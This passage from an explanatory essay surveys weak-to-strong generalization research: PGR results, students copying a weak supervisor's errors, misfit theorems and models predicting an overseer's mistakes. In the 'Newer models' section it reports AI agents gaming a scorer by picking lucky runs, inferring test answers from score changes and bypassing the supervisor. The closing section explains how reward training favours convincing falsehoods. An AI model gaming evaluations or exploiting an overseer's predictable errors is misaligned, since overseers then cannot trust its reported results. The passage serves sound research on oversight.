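If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 50%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of zero. PGR doesn't depend on the size of the gap, so a gain from 78% to 79% under a ceiling of 80% also gives a PGR of 50%.

The team used 22 language datasets, converted to yes-or-no questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the mood of a text. They also used chess puzzles, where the model has to find the best move, and reward modelling, where it predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. Reward modelling is the closest of the three to real oversight, because developers use reward models to score a chatbot's replies during training. The supervisor gave soft labels on the language and reward tasks, but only its most probable move in chess.

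### How much of the gap the students closed

Students beat their supervisors in almost every combination of model sizes, but by very different amounts. On the language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. In chess, students recovered close to none of the gap with the smallest supervisors and more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. The share recovered fell as students grew in chess but rose on the language tasks. In reward modelling, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

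PGR compares the student with its supervisor, so it can miss harm that the training does to the student. The larger models could solve many chess puzzles before this training, because their pretraining data included games by players rated 1,800 or higher. Some students of much weaker supervisors learnt to play below their own level and ended up worse at the puzzles than the same model with no extra training.

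### Signs of copying

After plain training, students often agreed with their supervisor on noticeably more test items than the supervisor got right, so they must have shared some of its errors. Suppose the supervisor gets 70 of 100 questions right and the student agrees with it on 82. At most 70 of those shared answers can be correct, so at least 12 are mistakes.

A student and its supervisor would share some mistakes even without copying. To control for this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at the questions that the supervisor got wrong but the same student model got right when trained on true labels. The weakly supervised student answered 71.9% of these correctly. On the other 28.1% it gave the supervisor's wrong answer, although the same model could have learnt the right one. They trained their students with an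 extra loss term that rewards confidence, which Burns and colleagues had found to reduce copying, so the 28.1% figure might be higher with plain training.

The timing of the errors also suggests that the student was copying its supervisor. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of a single pass over the data. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so this can't be ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples. It was learning general patterns in the supervisor's labels, and it learned the accurate patterns before the mistaken ones.

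Burns and colleagues estimated how much performance each student lost by training past its best point, which they found by checking it against the true labels throughout training. Stopping there would have added about 5 percentage points of PGR in reward modelling and about 15 on the language tasks. On the language tasks, they also tried stopping when the student best matched the supervisor's labels on held-out questions, which needs no true labels, but the ideal stopping point was still about 10 points better. Taking the best of many noisy measurements overstates these gains a little. A developer also couldn't find the ideal stopping point on questions whose answers nobody knows.

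The students' internal activity followed the truth more closely than their answers did. Burns and colleagues fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, using true labels. Averaged over several language tasks, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the pretrained model | 72% |
| Probe on the student after training on weak labels | 78% |
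| Full training on true labels | 82% |

The probe also did noticeably better than the student's own answers. Training on flawed labels had made the truth easier to read from the model's activations, even though its outputs picked up some of the supervisor's mistakes. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to train a direct translator, but the probe was trained on true labels.

### Larger students copied fewer mistakes

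Larger students agreed less with their supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although Burns and colleagues had expected more capable students to be better at imitation. This happened even though training rewarded matching the supervisor and larger models have more capacity to fit whatever they are trained on. In chess and reward modelling, training ran to the end, so early stopping did not limit copying. On the language tasks, the stopping rule favoured the point at which the student best matched its supervisor. The trend also held when the team compared probabilities instead of top answers.

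Their explanation is that the errors of smaller pretrained models may be hard for larger pretrained models to fit, at least with limited data. This resembles Stanton and colleagues' finding that student models with enough capacity to copy their teachers still failed to do so. The research group EleutherAI, which repeated the experiment with open models, describes the same idea in terms of prior probability. Pretraining makes the truth more probable at first than the supervisor's habits, and although the habits fit the labels better, only a large number of labels can overcome that initial advantage.

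One result from reward modelling supports this account. Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which replies people preferred, and then trained it on the supervisor's labels. The added first step raised PGR by 10 to 20 points, even when measured against a ceiling model that had the same preparation.

The fall in copying is sometimes small. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) also measured agreement for students of several sizes, and with plain training, agreement fell only from 90% to 87% as student size increased.

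The trend could also reverse with a human overseer. As Burns and colleagues caution about imitation, their students had little practice at predicting small models, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting people.

### More labels can remove the advantage

EleutherAI used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model to supervise an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. On four of its 25 datasets every model was nearly perfect, and on the other 21 the student beat its supervisor. The team then tried to widen the margin by training a fresh student on the first student's answers, changing the loss function and removing labels that looked wrong, but none of these methods reliably helped.

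Several later studies looked at what happens when the student trains for longer or on more data. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports significant overfitting to weak labels in three families of language models on two mathematics benchmarks. Discarding the wrong labels to reduce this overfitting can make the remaining questions worse as training material, and students then do poorly on hard problems. The paper's method improves both the labels and the questions, and for some models it recovered the whole performance gap. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from theory, with supporting experiments, that a strong model should not train too long on a weak model's labels.

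*Distillation Scaling Laws* measured the effect over a much wider range, from 8 billion to 512 billion tokens of teacher-labelled text. Larger students beat their smaller teachers only when the amount of text was limited. With enough text, their loss rose again until it equalled the teacher's. A larger student can represent whatever function the teacher computes, and with enough examples of the teacher's output, it learns that function.

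Even a student with no extra capacity can beat its teacher if it trains on few enough of the teacher's labels. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse linear regression where both models use the same formula and training rule. The teacher learns from noisy true labels. The student fits the teacher's predictions on m new inputs exactly, and where several solutions fit, it takes the one with the smallest coefficients. If m is smaller than the number of coefficients, the labels determine the student's solution only along m directions. The student inherits what the teacher learnt along those directions and loses both the signal and the noise in the rest.

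The student loses too much signal when it has too few labels, and in some conditions too many labels pass on so much of the teacher's noise that the student's advantage disappears. The useful range of label counts depends on how the data vary and how much noise was in the teacher's training labels, and there can be two separate ranges.

More labels are not always harmful, however. Zeinalpour and Najafi also study a student with more features than its teacher. If the number of labels limits the student, there is again a best range. If the student's number of features is the tighter limit, that number alone determines how much of the teacher's error the student inherits, and extra labels only make the student's estimates more precise.

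For human oversight, these results mean that a good PGR at one amount of data doesn't guarantee a good PGR at ten times that amount. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the reward models' performance began to decline within one pass through the data.

### What the student knows beforehand

The gain also depends on pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, repeated the experiment with snapshots saved during pretraining, 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. Models with about 1 billion parameters supervised the students built from these snapshots, and the task was to judge whether replies were helpful or harmless. Students built from early snapshots (roughly the first 15 for Pythia) did no better than their supervisor. Later students overtook the supervisor, and after that their accuracy levelled off and fluctuated.

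The accuracy with which a linear probe could read the right answers from a snapshot was a good predictor of the student's performance. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in student performance. Part of this relationship is built into the experiment, because Yao and colleagues left the pretrained model unchanged and trained only a linear layer on top, so the student could use only what the snapshot already represented.

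Their theory makes the role of the starting point explicit. If pretraining puts the student close enough to the truth, the squared distance that remains after T steps of training has an upper bound of roughly

r^T × D₀ + (1 − r^T) × D∞

D₀ is a limit on the starting distance, and r is slightly below 1, so the starting point matters less with every step. D∞ is a floor that rises with the supervisor's bias. The student improves quickly at first, then stops improving near the floor. The guarantee doesn't cover a student that starts far away, and in the paper's model a randomly initialised one fails even with true labels. In simulations, students with a good start soon beat the supervisor, but over 2,000 steps their error rose back towards the supervisor's level.

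Burns and colleagues ran a version with images to see whether the gain depends on answers leaked in the pretraining text. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the student had been pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from pictures without labels. The student still did much better than AlexNet. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) made the test harder by adding distortions to the images. In that test, a method that combined several AlexNet supervisors usually beat them and did better than plain weak-to-strong training.

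Weak teachers can help during pretraining too, but only as a supplement to real text. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters partly on real text and partly on a teacher's probabilities for the next token. A teacher with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on less text than the student, improved the student's average benchmark accuracy by 1.3% relative to ordinary pretraining. The teacher's probabilities had a weight of only 0.2, and the student became slightly worse at predicting text. The real text corrects the teacher's errors in this set-up, but an overseer's labels can't correct their own errors.

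### Which supervisors help most

A supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to how much its student will gain. Goel and colleagues looked instead at how similar the supervisor's mistakes were to those of the student before training. Their measure subtracts the agreement to be expected from the two models' accuracies alone:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

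If two models are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they should agree on 68% of the questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree on 84% instead, their similarity is 0.5, which is the agreement above 68% divided by the largest possible excess (0.16/0.32). The full measure uses the models' probabilities instead of their top answers.

The experiment paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of the language tasks. The average accuracies were:

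| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after training on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on true labels | 86.3% |
| Estimated ceiling for combining the last model's knowledge with the supervisor's | 89.2% |

The less similar the supervisor and student were, the more the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the gap in their accuracy, the correlation weakened to −0.35 but remained statistically significant. This doesn't establish that dissimilarity causes the gain. To show that, researchers would have to make a model less similar without making it less capable.

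Other evidence suggests that students pick up real knowledge from their supervisors. On questions that the supervisor got right and the student trained on true labels got wrong, the weakly supervised student was right 42.2% of the time. Some of these successes may be luck, because two training runs of the same model will differ on borderline questions. But if the supervisor knows things that the student doesn't, the usual ceiling is too low. From the averages in the table, PGR is about 46% against the usual ceiling and 33% against the higher one.

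*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), using its own training method, found larger improvements when supervisor and student were closer in size. For example, a 7-billion-parameter student improved more with a 7-billion-parameter supervisor than with a 1.5-billion one. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding, but the two are compatible because a larger supervisor is usually more accurate, and models of the same size can still make different mistakes. The best supervisor would be accurate and make different mistakes from its student. Across 130 language models, Goel and colleagues found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, so such supervisors may be getting harder to find among AI models.

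Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out exactly which errors get through, for students that fit a linear formula to a fixed set of features. They divide the supervisor's squared error into a part that the student's features can represent and a part that they can't. The student inherits all of the first part and none of the second:

student's error = error of a student trained on true labels + inherited error

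Suppose a student trained on true labels would have an error of 1, and two supervisors each have an error of 5:

| | Error the student can represent | Error it can't represent | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First supervisor | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second supervisor | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The supervisors are equally inaccurate, but only the first supervisor's student becomes more accurate than its supervisor. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) report a related result in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They compare the student's and supervisor's internal representations and find that a student can correct some errors no matter how closely it fits the labels.

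Li and Cai also prove that it's impossible to tell from the supervisors' answers alone which supervisor to trust. They construct two cases in which the supervisors' predictions and the resulting students are the same. In one case, the first supervisor's student has an error 1 higher than the supervisor's, and in the other its error is 3 lower. Telling the cases apart requires information about the true answers, though a small number of true labels may be enough.

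This is an analogy, because language models are not linear formulas on fixed features. Still, it gives another reason to expect models trained on human writing to inherit human mistakes, since they can probably represent many of those mistakes.

### Newer models

By 2026 the plain method had not improved much. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Qwen1.5-0.5B supervise the newer Qwen3-4B on judging which of two chat replies was better. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and the best reached a PGR of 23%.

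They then gave the problem to nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. After a combined 800 hours of work, the agents found a method with a PGR of 97%. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked for scoring, and some exploited this by picking lucky training runs or working out test answers from changes in the score. Others bypassed the supervisor, including one that noticed the most common answer to mathematics problems was usually right and had the student choose it every time. The researchers disqualified the shortcuts they detected, but these shortcuts show that PGR can rise without the student learning anything from its supervisor.

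A fairer test is whether the methods work on tasks that the agents had not optimised for. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the results for the two best:

| | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Best method | 94% | 47% |
| Second-best method | 75% | Worse than no improvement |

The second method relied on the student's own untrained answers, which were much less accurate on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, performance rose by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they failed to draw out the model's knowledge because they had it choose between two replies with a single token, without letting it reason first.

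## Why predictable errors get copied and random ones do not

When an overseer is right 80% of the time, an ideal learner that fits its labels as well as possible may be right on every question if the overseer's errors are random, but on only 80% of them if the errors follow a pattern. In an appendix to their 2023 paper, Burns and colleagues compared the two cases in real models by keeping the share of wrong labels fixed and changing only which labels were wrong.

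### Equally accurate labels, different errors

In their first experiment, they ran SciQ, a set of science questions, through a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal features, a long list of numbers for each question. The student was a linear probe on all of these features, and each supervisor was a linear probe on only the first few. The student could therefore reproduce any supervisor exactly by giving the remaining features no weight. They trained the supervisors on 10,000 questions with true labels, then trained the student on the supervisors' hard labels for another 13,000.

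For comparison, the team also made labels by flipping true ones at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisors'. A third set combined the two kinds of error:

| Source of the wrong labels | Can the student predict them? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor that uses some of the student's features | Yes | The student is hardly better than the supervisor |
| Random flips of the true labels | No | The student is much more accurate than its labels |
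| A supervisor with 300 features, plus random flips | Only the supervisor's own errors | The student is about as accurate as the supervisor was before the flips |

In the first case, the student agreed with its supervisor on far more questions than the supervisor got right, so it had copied errors. It still didn't agree on every question, probably because it was trained on limited data with a mild penalty on large weights. In the mixed case, the student copied the predictable errors but not the random ones.

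A second experiment trained whole language models on the usual language tasks. For each dataset, the team flipped enough of the true labels to match a weak model's error rate. They chose which labels to flip by one of several rules: at random, on the longest prompts, on the shortest, where a strong model trained on true labels was least confident, or where that model was most confidently right. The students' PGR differed greatly between these label sets.

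Students also learnt some kinds of error sooner than others. Students of a real weak model often improved before they learnt its errors, but when the errors fell on the longest prompts, students learnt them much sooner. When labels were flipped at random, students often kept improving throughout training. Prompt length has little to do with the right answer, but a language model can readily detect it, so "wrong on long prompts" is an easy rule to learn.

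Burns and colleagues then made copying as easy as they could. They added a sentence to every prompt, in which the speaker gave the weak supervisor's verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", and asked what the student thought. The student could now match the supervisor perfectly by repeating one word. Average PGR was 0.2%, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. A loss term that rewards confidence had raised PGR to about 80% on the original tasks, but with the added sentence, PGR averaged only 4.6% and varied widely between tasks.

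A model that is very good at predicting people may be able to work out the overseer's answer with little extra difficulty, even though no human overseer writes that answer into the question. The model would then be in much the same position as these students.

### The part of an error that the student can't represent

A theorem from Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gives the size of this effect for models that output numbers. Picture every possible way of answering all the questions as a point in space. The squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their answers. A student can reach only some of these points, and with unlimited labels, training takes it to the reachable point nearest its supervisor. If the truth is also reachable, then

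student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

where the misfit is the squared distance that remains between the student and the supervisor after training.

The simplest case is a linear probe, whose reachable points form a flat surface. The student is the point on that surface nearest the supervisor, and the line between them meets the surface at a right angle, so the truth, the student and the supervisor form a right-angled triangle. Suppose the supervisor's error has two parts at right angles to each other, one of size 3 and one of size 4. Its squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. If the student can represent only the part of size 3, it has a squared error of 9, a gain of 16 over the supervisor. If it can represent only the part of size 4, it has a squared error of 16, a gain of 9. The gain equals the squared size of the part that the student can't represent, which is also the misfit.

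The theorem also holds when the surface isn't flat, as long as it is convex, meaning that any blend of two reachable points is also reachable. If the student moved slightly from its final position towards the truth, it would therefore still be at a reachable point. But its final position was already the reachable point nearest the supervisor, so the move can't bring it closer to the supervisor. This means the angle at the student is at least 90 degrees, which makes the gain at least as large as the misfit.

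A random error doesn't depend on the question, so no student can represent it, and with unlimited labels the student learns none of it. With a limited number of labels, the student picks up some of it. For a linear student with d coefficients and n labels, random errors with variance σ² add roughly σ²d/n to the squared error. With 100 coefficients and a variance of 1, that is about 0.01 for 10,000 labels and 0.001 for 100,000. A predictable error of size 3 that the student inherits adds 9, and more labels don't reduce that.

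Charikar and colleagues tested the theorem on 100 artificial tasks and on three datasets of molecular properties such as solubility. For the molecules, the strong model was a 12-layer transformer and the supervisors were 2-layer transformers. The gains closely matched the misfits in both settings. The theorem also suggests choosing among students of different supervisors by picking the one with the smallest value of supervisor error minus misfit. On one molecular dataset, this method picked the best of eight students, although it didn't rank the other seven perfectly. The method requires the supervisors' true errors, which nobody has for questions that people can't check.

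The misfit measures an improvement only if the student can come close to the truth. When the team swapped the two models so that the better one supervised, the misfit instead measured how much accuracy the student had lost. The same thing happened without a swap when they cut the pretraining data from 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each to 5 tasks with 250 each. The larger network then learnt worse features than the smaller one, so when the two disagreed, the larger one was usually wrong. A developer therefore can't conclude that a model is right just because it disagrees with its overseer.

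Language models are usually trained to pick between answers using cross-entropy loss, which the original theorem doesn't cover. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to cross-entropy. Because the set of answers a real classifier can give is rarely convex, the paper also studies blends of k strong models. For these blends, the result holds up to an extra error that vanishes as k grows.

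### Errors that are possible but costly to copy

Most of a real supervisor's errors are predictable, and the student can represent them. A weak model that misjudges a question will misjudge it the same way every time. For this reason, *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) argues that theories of noisy labels don't apply to such a supervisor. The paper shows that a student can still correct these errors if copying them would force it to make other errors.

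Suppose a supervisor labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". It gets "an incredible waste of time" wrong and "a horrible waste of time" right. A student that treats similar sentences alike must give both the same answer. If the supervisor mislabels 100 reviews, and copying those labels would make the student contradict the supervisor on 300 similar reviews that it labelled correctly, the student fits its training labels better by correcting the 100. But if only 20 similar reviews were labelled correctly, it fits better by copying the errors. Correction therefore requires large groups of mislabelled examples to be similar to many correctly labelled ones, a property Lang and colleagues call "expansion".

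By this account, scattered mistakes are safer than mistakes concentrated among similar cases. If an overseer misjudges every scene with a reflection in the lens, most scenes similar to a mislabelled one are mislabelled too.

How the student represents the reviews also matters. A student that only counts words can fit the supervisor's rule perfectly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", and learn nothing else. Lang and colleagues instead trained a linear probe on SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents the meaning of sentences. The probe was more accurate than the rule on reviews that contained either word, and did reasonably well on reviews that contained neither, which the supervisor had left unlabelled.

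*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) follows this kind of correction through training in a simple image model. The images contain easy signals, hard signals or both. In the paper's illustration, a dog's face is the easy signal and its tail is the hard one. The supervisor is a linear network that can't learn to use the hard signal, so it is right only half the time on images that contain nothing else. The student is a two-layer network that can learn both signals.

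When a photograph shows both the face and the tail, the supervisor uses the face to label it correctly, and the student can learn from that label what a tail means. The student can then recognise dogs from the tail alone, even though half of its labels for tail-only photographs are wrong. The proof requires photographs with both signals to be much more common than photographs with only the hard one. If the overseer never sees the hard signal alongside an easy one, the student can't learn the hard signal this way.

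The correction may not last if training continues. Oh and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data, the student can reach almost zero test error while still disagreeing with many of its training labels. In their experiments, continuing to train the student until it fitted every label raised its test error back to roughly the supervisor's level. With less data, a student that fits every label can still do almost perfectly, but only if it has more than a certain number of examples. With fewer, it memorises irrelevant details of each image and does badly.

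### Why the most accurate supervisor can be the wrong choice

The misfit theorem also explains why a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its student will do. Suppose one supervisor has a squared error of 101, of which its student can represent only 1, and another has a squared error of 17, of which its student can represent 16. If both students can represent the truth, the first supervisor's student ends up with an error of 1 and the second's with an error of 16, even though the second supervisor is far more accurate.

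Li and Cai prove that the same mistake can hurt the student when developers combine several supervisors. Weighting the supervisors to make their combined labels as accurate as possible can leave the student with many times more avoidable error than the best weighting would. The accuracy-based weighting gives almost no weight to a supervisor with large errors, even if the student would have filtered those errors out. In their simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they were structured. They leave open how often real supervisors have structured errors.

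A student that can't fully represent the truth adds its own error to whatever it inherits from the supervisor. Take the earlier supervisor, whose error has parts of size 3 and 4. If training on true labels would leave the student with an error of 12, training on this supervisor's labels leaves it with 21 or 28, depending on which part it inherits, and 28 is worse than the supervisor's own 25. In general, a supervisor with an error of 25 could leave this student with any error from 12 to 37.

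Unlabelled data can't reveal these errors. In the two worlds that Li and Cai construct to prove this, the true answers are the same except that plus and minus are reversed, and everything a developer can observe without them is identical:

| | First supervisor's error | Its student's error | Second supervisor's error | Its student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 3.25 | 4.25 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
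| Second world | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3.25 | 4.25 |

In the first world, a developer should use the first supervisor directly, because training a student on its labels makes things worse. In the second world, the same training helps, but the second supervisor would have been a better choice.

A developer who wants to weight m supervisors needs to estimate at most m − 1 numbers from true labels, however large the student is. The expected shortfall relative to the best weighting is at most v²(m − 1)/n, where n is the number of true labels and v² is a limit on their average squared size. With five supervisors, v² = 1 and 400 true labels, this bound is 0.01. Li and Cai warn that randomly chosen labels may miss rare cases, which could include an overseer's blind spot.

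Students copy predictable errors and discard random ones when they fit their labels as closely as they can. But developers often add a penalty that shrinks a student's outputs towards zero, and a supervisor's mistake can then cancel the error the penalty introduces. If the true answer is 1 and the penalty halves the student's outputs, the student answers 0.5 when its supervisor correctly answers 1, and 1 when its supervisor wrongly answers 2.

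### When more labels hurt and when they help

If the student can represent the supervisor's errors, a shortage of labels may be the only thing that stops it from copying them. In the first case that Zeinalpour and Najafi analyse, the student and supervisor are identical linear models. A student with too few labels then keeps more of what the supervisor learnt in directions where the data vary a lot than in those where they vary little.

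This uneven loss is essential. If the data varied equally in every direction, the student would lose the same share of the teacher's knowledge as of its errors and could never do better than the teacher. It can gain when the teacher's errors lie more in the weak directions than its knowledge does. In simulations with 400 coefficients and a teacher trained on 200 noisy examples, the useful numbers of labels were:

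| How quickly the directions weaken | Variance of the noise in the teacher's training labels | Numbers of labels at which the student beats the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| More slowly (exponent 1.8) | 0.5 | From about 18 to just under 400 |
| More slowly (exponent 1.8) | 2 | Any number under 400 |
| More quickly (exponent 2.2) | 0.5 | From about 39 to just under 400 |
| More quickly (exponent 2.2) | 2 | 1 or 2, then from about 30 to just under 400 |

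The student's advantage shrinks to nothing as the number of labels approaches 400, the point at which it copies the teacher exactly.

In the paper's second model, where the student has more features than the teacher, extra labels can help, then hurt, then help again. Suppose 20 of 400 inputs carry the signal, the teacher has 16 features, and the student has 320. The paper's formulas, which are exact only for very large problems, predict that the student outperforms its teacher with between about 45 and 143 labels, does worse than the teacher from there to about 650, and outperforms it again above that.

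Some of the teacher's error is filtered out by a shortage of labels when there are fewer than 320, and by a shortage of features when there are more. Around 320 labels, the student has barely enough features to fit every label, and its error rises sharply.

More labels therefore do harm when only a shortage of labels kept the student from learning the overseer's errors, but not when something permanent keeps it from representing them.

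A penalty on large weights can also protect the student from the teacher's errors, depending on where those errors came from. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) compares how quickly the student's and teacher's errors fall as data increase. If noise in the teacher's training data causes most of its error, a suitable penalty and model size always let the student improve faster than the teacher. If most of the error comes from what the teacher systematically misses, this is possible only in some settings. The student never improves faster when the teacher's own penalty was already the best possible. In some cases, the student improves at the fastest rate any method could achieve even though the teacher's error never falls to zero.

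### Why larger students copied fewer errors

According to the misfit theorem, a student inherits whatever part of its supervisor's error it can represent. A larger student can usually represent more, so it should copy more of the error, but in the GPT-4-family experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors.

The amount of data explains some of this conflict. The theorem describes a student that has unlimited labels and has found the best possible fit. Burns and colleagues also expect unlimited labels to produce perfect imitation, but they trained their students only briefly on limited data. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, which used far more text, larger students did fall to their teacher's level.

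The second model from Zeinalpour and Najafi shows how the effect of size can reverse with the number of labels. With the same inputs and teacher as before, their formulas give:

| Labels | Students that beat the teacher | Largest students |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | About 26 to 94 features, or more than 430 | Better than the teacher |
| 800 | About 25 to 395 features | Exact copies of the teacher above 400 features |

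A very large student has the capacity to copy the teacher, but 200 labels give it too little information to do so, while 800 give it enough. In an experiment that varied only the student's size, a larger size would protect against copying with 200 labels and cause it with 800.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, give another reason why a larger student might help. They prove a version of the misfit result that doesn't require convexity or a student able to represent the truth. Their version averages over the teachers that different training runs could have produced. The student is guaranteed to beat its teacher on average if it is close to the mean of the teachers that could have led to it, and those teachers differ. In an example with linear regression and a penalty on large weights, making the student large enough brings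 it to that mean. Averaging removes the teachers' individual quirks but keeps the errors they all share, as a vote among many labellers does.

Pretraining may also make the truth easier to learn as models grow, while a small supervisor's errors stay about as hard to learn. Burns and colleagues conjecture that, of two models equally good at a task, the one better at imitating its supervisor would generalise worse. Their results with probes on SciQ fit this, since the probes had every feature needed to imitate the supervisor and barely outperformed it.

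Larger models would probably learn both the true answer and a human overseer's answer more easily, because larger models trained on human writing should know more about the world and about how people misjudge it. Whether copying rises or falls with size would then depend on which kind of knowledge improves faster. The experiments with small-model supervisors can't measure that. A test would need students of several sizes trained on real human errors, with enough labels to see whether the larger ones start copying later or never do.

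## Predicting a judge and being rewarded for the judge's approval

To act as a human simulator, a model must predict the mistakes of an overseer who usually knows less than it does. Researchers who build simulated learners to test AI tutors face the same problem, so their measurements give some idea of how well current models can do this.

### Simulating someone who knows less

A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one works out 182 − 125 as 63 instead of 57. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, asked seven language models to play pupils with misconceptions like this. Each model received a problem and the pupil's wrong answer, but not the misconception behind it. A teacher's comment followed, which addressed the pupil's misconception, addressed a different one, or said only that the answer was wrong. A faithful simulation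 should switch to the right answer mainly when the comment addresses the actual misconception, so the researchers calculated

selective flip score = F(right misconception) − ½ [F(different misconception) + F(no explanation)]

where F is the share of cases in which the model switches to the right answer. On arithmetic problems, three of the models did as follows:

| Model | Right misconception | Different misconception | No explanation | Score |
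|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

The models mostly solved the problem as soon as a comment hinted at an error, and those best at solving it tended to score lowest. Several could write coherent reasoning that fitted the misconception, but abandoned it after the teacher's next comment. Real pupils also sometimes find the right answer after a vague hint. The study didn't measure how often, so a perfectly faithful model might score well below 1.

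Jiang, Tan and colleagues (*HACHIMI-II*, 2026) blame the role-play itself, because it asks a model to suppress what it knows. Predicting what a particular learner will do uses that knowledge. Suppose someone walks 300 metres at 10 metres a minute and returns at 15. The average speed is 12, but a learner who simply averages the two speeds will answer 12.5. A model that knows how to solve the problem can identify where this learner will go wrong.

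The system infers the learner's current state from past work, then writes an answer within the limits of that state. In tests on tutoring conversations, role-playing models made no error in 82% to 93% of the turns where the real learner made a mistake. The system reproduced the type, location and cause of the real error in 31.5% of cases on one dataset and 56.5% on another, compared with at most 17.2% and 11.0%, respectively, for role-play. It also made many errors that the learners didn't make. On the second dataset, the published scores imply that only about a quarter of its errors matched a real one.

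That system used prompts alone. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, instead trained a model with 4 billion parameters, first on the records of many learners and then on those of one. They compared it with GPT-5.4, a much larger model that received the learner's history in its prompt:

| Task | Trained on the learner | GPT-5.4 with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the move a chess player made | 51.5% | 23.2% |
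| Choose the answer a mathematics student gave | 63.8% | 61.2% |
| Match the errors in a language learner's essays (score) | 0.56 | 0.51 |

In chess, a model trained on human games and given only the player's rating predicted 45.4% of moves correctly. Adding data about the individual player raised that by about six points, so much of what is predictable about a player's moves seems to come from the player's level. A one-day study posted in July 2026 found that newer models could match an older model's level of ability but not its particular answers.

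An overseer's labels record what a particular judge decided, and a model that is only prompted lacks this kind of data. A model that imitates a weak student poorly when prompted might therefore still learn to predict its overseer well if developers train it on thousands of the overseer's judgements.

Overseers often work in groups, and predicting a group's answers is a different task from predicting one person's. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 45 models could predict how people's answers would divide, using 20 datasets that range from moral dilemmas to economic games. A perfect prediction scores 100, and predicting an equal split scores 0. If 70% of people choose one of two answers and the model predicts 58%, it has covered 8 of the 20 points between an equal split and the actual figure, so it scores about 40.

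The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Today's models are probably better, since scores rose with model size. Scores also correlated at 0.94 with results on a test of knowledge and reasoning, so models seem to get better at predicting people as they get better at finding right answers. Standard instruction training improved predictions where most people agree and worsened them where people are divided. This suggests that the training would also make models better at predicting a misconception that nearly all overseers share.

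### Why reward is different from copied labels

A model that copies labels learns to match answers the overseer has already given. Under reinforcement learning, the overseer instead scores answers that the model writes itself. If π(a) is the probability that the model gives answer a, and r(a) is that answer's average score, training tries to increase

expected reward = Σ π(a) r(a)

The sum is highest when the model always gives the answer with the highest average score, however small that answer's lead.

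Suppose a question has one true answer and one that is false but convincing, and an overseer who sees both picks the convincing one six times in ten. A model that copies these choices gives the convincing answer a probability of 0.6 and the true one 0.4. Suppose instead that the model earns one point whenever the overseer picks its answer. The true answer is worth 0.4 points on average and the convincing one 0.6, so the model earns the most by always giving the convincing one.

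Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best probability for each answer is proportional to its original probability multiplied by exp(r(a)/β). For a model that originally gives the true answer 90% of the time, the result is:

| Penalty strength β | True answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 0.42 |
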